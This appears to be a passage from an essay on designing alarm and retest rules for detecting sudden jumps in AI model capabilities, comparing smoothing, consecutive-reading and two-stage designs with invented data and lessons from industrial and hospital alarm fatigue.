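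That gain applies to ranking models across many kinds of work. A pooled score would dilute a jump in one narrow ability, so the best second test for detecting such a jump measures the same ability with new tasks and a different scaffold. If the second test's errors were no larger than the first's and had a correlation of only 0.3 with them, the mean of the two scores would have a variance of at most 0.65σ². Averaging repeats whose errors have a correlation of 0.74 can't reduce the variance below 0.74σ², however many are run.

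An outside tester who runs new tests also makes errors that are independent of the company's. One who only reviews the company's data inherits any faults in it, but doesn't share the company's interest in the result. Even with wide access at Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### Other ways to combine speed and steadiness

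The simplest addition is to publish raw readings next to smoothed ones. If an indicator jumps from 100 to 110, a weighted average that gives the newest reading a weight of 0.2 first shows 102, but a reader who also sees the raw 110 knows that something needs checking. The drawback is that people will treat every reading that is high by chance as news, so the publisher should also report the usual size of the noise and the result of any retest.

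A monitor can also run one detector for large jumps and another for slow drift, much like the two charts that Lucas and Saccucci combine, but the detectors' false alarms add up. If each gives one false alarm per 100 readings, the pair gives almost one per 50. To get back to one per 100, each detector has to give half as many. By Lorden's formula, this adds about 1.4 readings to the delay in detecting a 1σ jump and 0.15 for a 3σ jump. Kaplan's plan to watch several indicators together has the same drawback.

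A monitor can also react faster to rises than to falls. OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of a standard for industrial software, describes separate settings for the delay before an alarm sounds (on-delay) and the delay before it clears (off-delay). An AI indicator could follow every rise immediately but move only a fifth of the way toward each lower reading. One faulty reading of 150 would then keep it above an alarm line of 106 for nine more readings, so the monitor needs a way to cancel a reading that a retest has disproved.

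Deadlines prevent an alarm from staying unresolved. In the OPC Foundation standard, an alarm can sound again if nobody has fixed the problem within a set time. For AI, a temporary safeguard could become permanent unless tests clear the model within a month. That is realistic, since OpenAI took 25 days to confirm Astra's abilities. The deadline gives the developer a reason to test quickly, but also to choose an easy test that will clear the model.

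Frequent small tests may offer the largest gain. In the following invented comparison, a full test detects 80% of real jumps and a small one detects 60%. Both have a 5% false positive rate, their errors are independent, and jumps occur at random times.

| | Full test every quarter | Cheap test every month, full test after a positive |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay to first alarm | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
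| Average delay to a positive full test | 2.3 months | About 2 months |
| False alarms from the full test | One in 5 years | One in 33 years |
| Full tests when nothing has changed | 4 a year | 0.6 a year |

The monthly design does better on every line, even though its first test is worse. But it would never detect an ability the cheap test doesn't cover, so a monitor still needs some full tests on a fixed schedule.

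### Delay timers in factories and hospitals

Process plants have used repeated-measurement rules, called delay timers, for decades. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculated their effect for a simulated sensor that takes one reading a second. The alarm starts after a set number of consecutive readings above the limit and stops after the same number below it.

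| Readings required in a row | Share of normal time with the alarm on | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.2 readings |
| 2 | 14% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1% | 7.7 |

A delay of 7.7 readings is less than eight seconds in this plant. With quarterly AI tests it would be almost two years.

A short delay can also remove most alarms in hospitals. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns and found that 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced those and made the rest 30 seconds late.

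Another reason delay timers suit machines is that many brief spikes are real but harmless, such as the large current a motor draws when it starts. But an ability that appears in a finished AI model does not go away after a few seconds, so the only reason to take a second reading is to check whether the first was wrong.

### The case against very sensitive triggers

Industry also provides the strongest evidence against alarms that sound too easily. Adnan cites an industry benchmark that recommends an average of at most six alarms an hour, but surveys found 36 in oil and gas plants, 48 in power plants and 54 in petrochemical plants. In the last ten minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, which injured 26 people, two operators faced 275 alarms. Because 87% of the plant's alarms had high priority, the operators could hardly tell which mattered, and they missed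 a stuck valve.

Adult intensive care units produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% need no action, according to studies cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. One nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said a colleague missed a patient's sudden drop in blood pressure because the alarm had been silenced. Training helped only a little in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, where nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before they received a manual on alarm management and to 47% afterwards.

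People can also explain away a real alarm. In July 2010 an Enbridge oil pipeline broke in Marshall, Michigan. According to Canada's National Energy Board, control room staff attributed the alarms to column separation, a gap in the liquid inside the pipe, and did not follow approved procedures. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that the line had had three such gaps in the previous year, and quotes a safety expert, Kuprewicz, who estimated that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. Operators restarted the line twice and learned of the break more than 17 hours after it happened, from an outside telephone call. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the official US accident report, found that 81% of the spilled oil came out during the two restarts.

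The same could happen to AI monitoring, especially if monitors test for many abilities. ASTM, a standards organisation, warns that groundwater monitoring programmes can make hundreds of comparisons each round, so even a 1% false positive rate virtually guarantees a false alarm.

Sensitive triggers also produce mostly false alarms when real jumps are rare. If the chance of a jump before testing is 0.5% instead of 5%, a positive result raises it only to 7%, which no longer justifies even the temporary safeguard. C_f also includes more than the interruption of one project. If false alarms lead staff to investigate only 60% of alarms, a test that detects 80% of jumps leads to action on only 48% of them. Developers may also avoid a test that could stop their work, or they may fall behind less careful rivals.

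These are good reasons to keep alarms few and to set a higher threshold for abilities that rarely jump, but weaker reasons to do nothing after an unexplained alarm. Cleaning up the Marshall spill cost more than $767 million, so by the cost rule, even a 1% chance of preventing such a spill would have justified a shutdown costing up to about $7.7 million. Much of the damage came from restarting the pipeline before anyone had explained the alarms. For an AI developer, the equivalent of keeping the pipeline shut would be to keep the temporary safeguard until a retest has cleared the model, whatever staff think caused the result.

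### Four designs on the same three series

In three invented series, an indicator normally rises by 3 points a quarter, and a reading typically misses the true level by 3 points. Each number below is a reading's distance above or below the old trend, which the monitor is assumed to know. The first ten are the same in all three series: 1, −3, 2, 0, −4, 7, −2, 3, −1 and −3. After the tenth, one series stays on the old trend, another rises by 4.5 points a quarter instead of 3, and the last jumps by 10 points. The random errors are the same in each.

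| Reading | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 2 | −5 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 5 |
| Change of pace | 3.5 | −2 | 5.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 17 |
| Jump | 12 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 15 |

The four designs work as follows:

- **Smoothing only:** the alarm sounds when a weighted average with weight 0.2, starting from zero, is at least 3 points above the trend.
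- **Three in a row:** it sounds after three consecutive readings of at least 6.
- **Parallel:** it sounds when the average reaches 3 or a single reading reaches 9.
- **Two-stage:** a reading of at least 6 starts a temporary safeguard and an immediate retest with new tasks. If the retest disagrees, another one decides.

The two-stage design needs retest results, which are also invented. After the 7 at reading 6, the retests give 2 and −1. In the series with the change of pace, they give 5 and 4 at reading 14, and 10 at reading 16. After the jump, the only retest gives 8.

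In the next table, 1 means the first reading after the change. The last column gives the long-run average number of readings between false alarms, assuming independent errors.

| Design | False alarms, steady trend | Alarm after change of pace | Alarm after jump | Readings per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing only | 0 | 5 | 3 | Roughly 1,100 |
| Three in a row | 0 | 8 | 5 | About 87,000 |
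| Parallel | 0 | 4 | 1 | Roughly 450 |
| Two-stage, temporary safeguard | 1 | 4 | 1 | 44 |
| Two-stage, confirmed | 0 | 6 | 1 | About 980 |

The three-in-a-row rule is the slowest in both cases, though it was unlucky here because the low reading of 5 reset the count. On average, it takes 3.6 readings to detect a jump of this size. The parallel design was lucky, since the first reading after such a jump falls below 9 a little over a third of the time. The temporary safeguard would miss only 9% of such jumps on the first reading.

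The two-stage design confirmed the jump within the same quarter, but it handled the change of pace less well. At reading 14 the true level was exactly 6 points above the old trend, so each retest had an even chance of falling short. Both did, so the safeguard ended, and it didn't start again until two quarters later. The weighted average would have raised an alarm in between, at reading 15, so a monitor who expects both kinds of change should add it to the two-stage design.

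With quarterly readings, one indicator would trigger the temporary safeguard by mistake about once every 11 years. With 20 independent indicators, this would happen about every six or seven months. That rate is tolerable if the safeguard means two weeks of closer monitoring, but probably not if it stops a training run.
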